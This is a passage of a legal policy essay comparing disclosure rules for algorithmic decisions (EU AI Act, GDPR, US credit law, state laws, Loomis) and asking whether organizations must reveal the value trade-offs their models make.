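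Most of these duties would not apply to some of the systems discussed earlier. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's motor vehicle laws, and Articles 13, 27 and 86 are not among them. The Act therefore does little for people put at risk by how a driverless car positions itself in its lane. To count as AI under the Act, a system must "infer" how to produce its outputs, so a short list of handwritten rules like Stanford's vaccine score may not qualify.

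Existing systems get a further exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives a company a reason not to correct an error like the one that lowered British cancer patients' liver scores, because the correction could bring the system under the full rules.

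### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before they used machine learning. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require a lender to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons, specifically and accurately, but not to explain exactly how each factor affected the application. The lender may, for example, list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

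This method would hide a tragic trade-off. Suppose the hospital's patients average 0.7 for urgency and 0.6 for benefit. Patient B is below average on urgency, at 0.5, and above average on benefit, at 0.8, so the hospital would tell her that she lost because of low urgency. That is true, but it makes the result sound like a deficiency in her and leaves out her stronger claim on benefit, which the hospital overrode. The omission matters less for a loan, where the lender is mostly protecting its money.

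The duty to give reasons may still affect which systems organizations build. An officer at one lender said the duty makes developers ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world" what they rely on. O'Shaughnessy thinks it may also lead lenders to prefer models they can interpret. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. The bureau had been more accommodating under the previous administration, so lenders cannot count on it to interpret the law consistently.

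State disclosure laws vary widely. O'Shaughnessy reports that Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers who use AI to evaluate video interviews to explain beforehand how it works and what general types of characteristics it considers. An employer can comply without saying how the AI weighs those characteristics. Idaho required much more openness about the models and data behind pretrial risk scores. A defendant there should have a better chance than Loomis did of learning how a program weighs his record, but he would still have to work out for himself which kind of fairness the court had given up.

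### What each rule requires

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | What | When | Must they state the trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Authors of the presentence report | Sentencing judge | Four warnings about COMPAS | Before sentencing | No |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Organization controlling the data | Person affected | Logic, significance and likely consequences | When collecting data, and on request | Not expressly |
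| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Information for using the system and assessing its risks | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Regulator | Groups affected and harms they risk | Before first use, from December 2027 | Only the harm |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | System's role and main elements of the decision | On request, apparently since August 2026 | Perhaps |
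| AI Act, technical documentation | Provider | Those checking compliance | Objective, parameters and technical trade-offs | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only technical ones |
| US credit rules | Lender | Rejected applicant | Principal reasons | After a refusal | No |
| Illinois video interview law | Employer | Job applicant | How the AI works and types of characteristics | Before the interview | No |

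### Grounds for withholding information

In Wisconsin, Northpointe could keep its weights from both the judge and the defendant as a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Companies must follow the same disclosure procedure for other people's personal data, so if B wanted to know why A ranked first, a court could examine A's record without automatically showing it to B.

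This form of partial disclosure is workable, but too slow for a patient who needs to find out why she was passed over for a liver. CK won a ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later, when the Court of Justice decided her case in February 2025.

A hospital may also find it hard to claim its weights as a trade secret. Under EU law, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A public hospital that sells nothing gains no obvious commercial value from keeping the weights secret. Its software supplier has a better claim, at least for the details of a model that competitors might copy.

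A court can protect a real trade secret and still let the other side see it. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, European courts can restrict documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side, plus each side's lawyers. A similar arrangement in Wisconsin would have let an expert for Loomis test COMPAS without revealing its formula to Northpointe's competitors.

The exemption for security is broader, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. These rules give less support to secrecy meant to prevent gaming. American credit notices are partly meant to help people improve their scores. This makes sense for credit because someone who pays off a debt usually becomes a safer borrower. An unnecessary heart pump, by contrast, raises a patient's rank for a transplant without making her sicker.

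An organization that has never measured a trade-off has no results to withhold. The Omnibus makes it easier to use sensitive data, such as race, to check for bias. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, for systems that are not high-risk, it lets organizations decide whether to check.

### Whether the American Constitution requires more

In 2025 some American legal scholars argued that unstated trade-offs in government algorithms raise a constitutional problem. They reasoned that a program that balances liberty against security, or equity against efficiency, exercises public power, which officials in a constitutional democracy must justify. They relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In their view, judges can no longer presume that an agency's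 automated decisions are lawful and must examine the values built into them.

*Loper Bright* supports only part of this. It concerns what a law means, and choosing a weight is often a policy decision that the law leaves to the agency. Suppose a statute requires an agency to distribute organs "according to medical need" and the agency's program gives most of the weight to expected benefit. A court could decide for itself whether expected benefit counts as medical need. If the statute requires only that the system be fair and efficient, the court has much less basis for rejecting w = 0.4 in favor of w = 0.7.

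The constitutional right to due process is a more direct basis for the argument, but *Loomis* counts against it. The Wisconsin court protected a defendant's chance to dispute the information used against him but did not require anyone to justify how the program weighed it. The argument also doesn't apply to most private companies, since the Constitution mainly restrains governments. And if every unstated trade-off were unconstitutional, jury verdicts given without reasons would be too, as would the vague compromises that legislators routinely pass.

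A narrower argument, which relies more on ordinary administrative law than on the Constitution, is more convincing. American agencies generally have to give reasons for their decisions when someone challenges them in court. An agency that cannot say how its model weighs urgency against benefit cannot give a real reason for ranking one person above another, and a court could strike down the ranking on that ground without deciding how the two should be weighed. The argument would help only people who learn that a program ranked them and can afford to sue.
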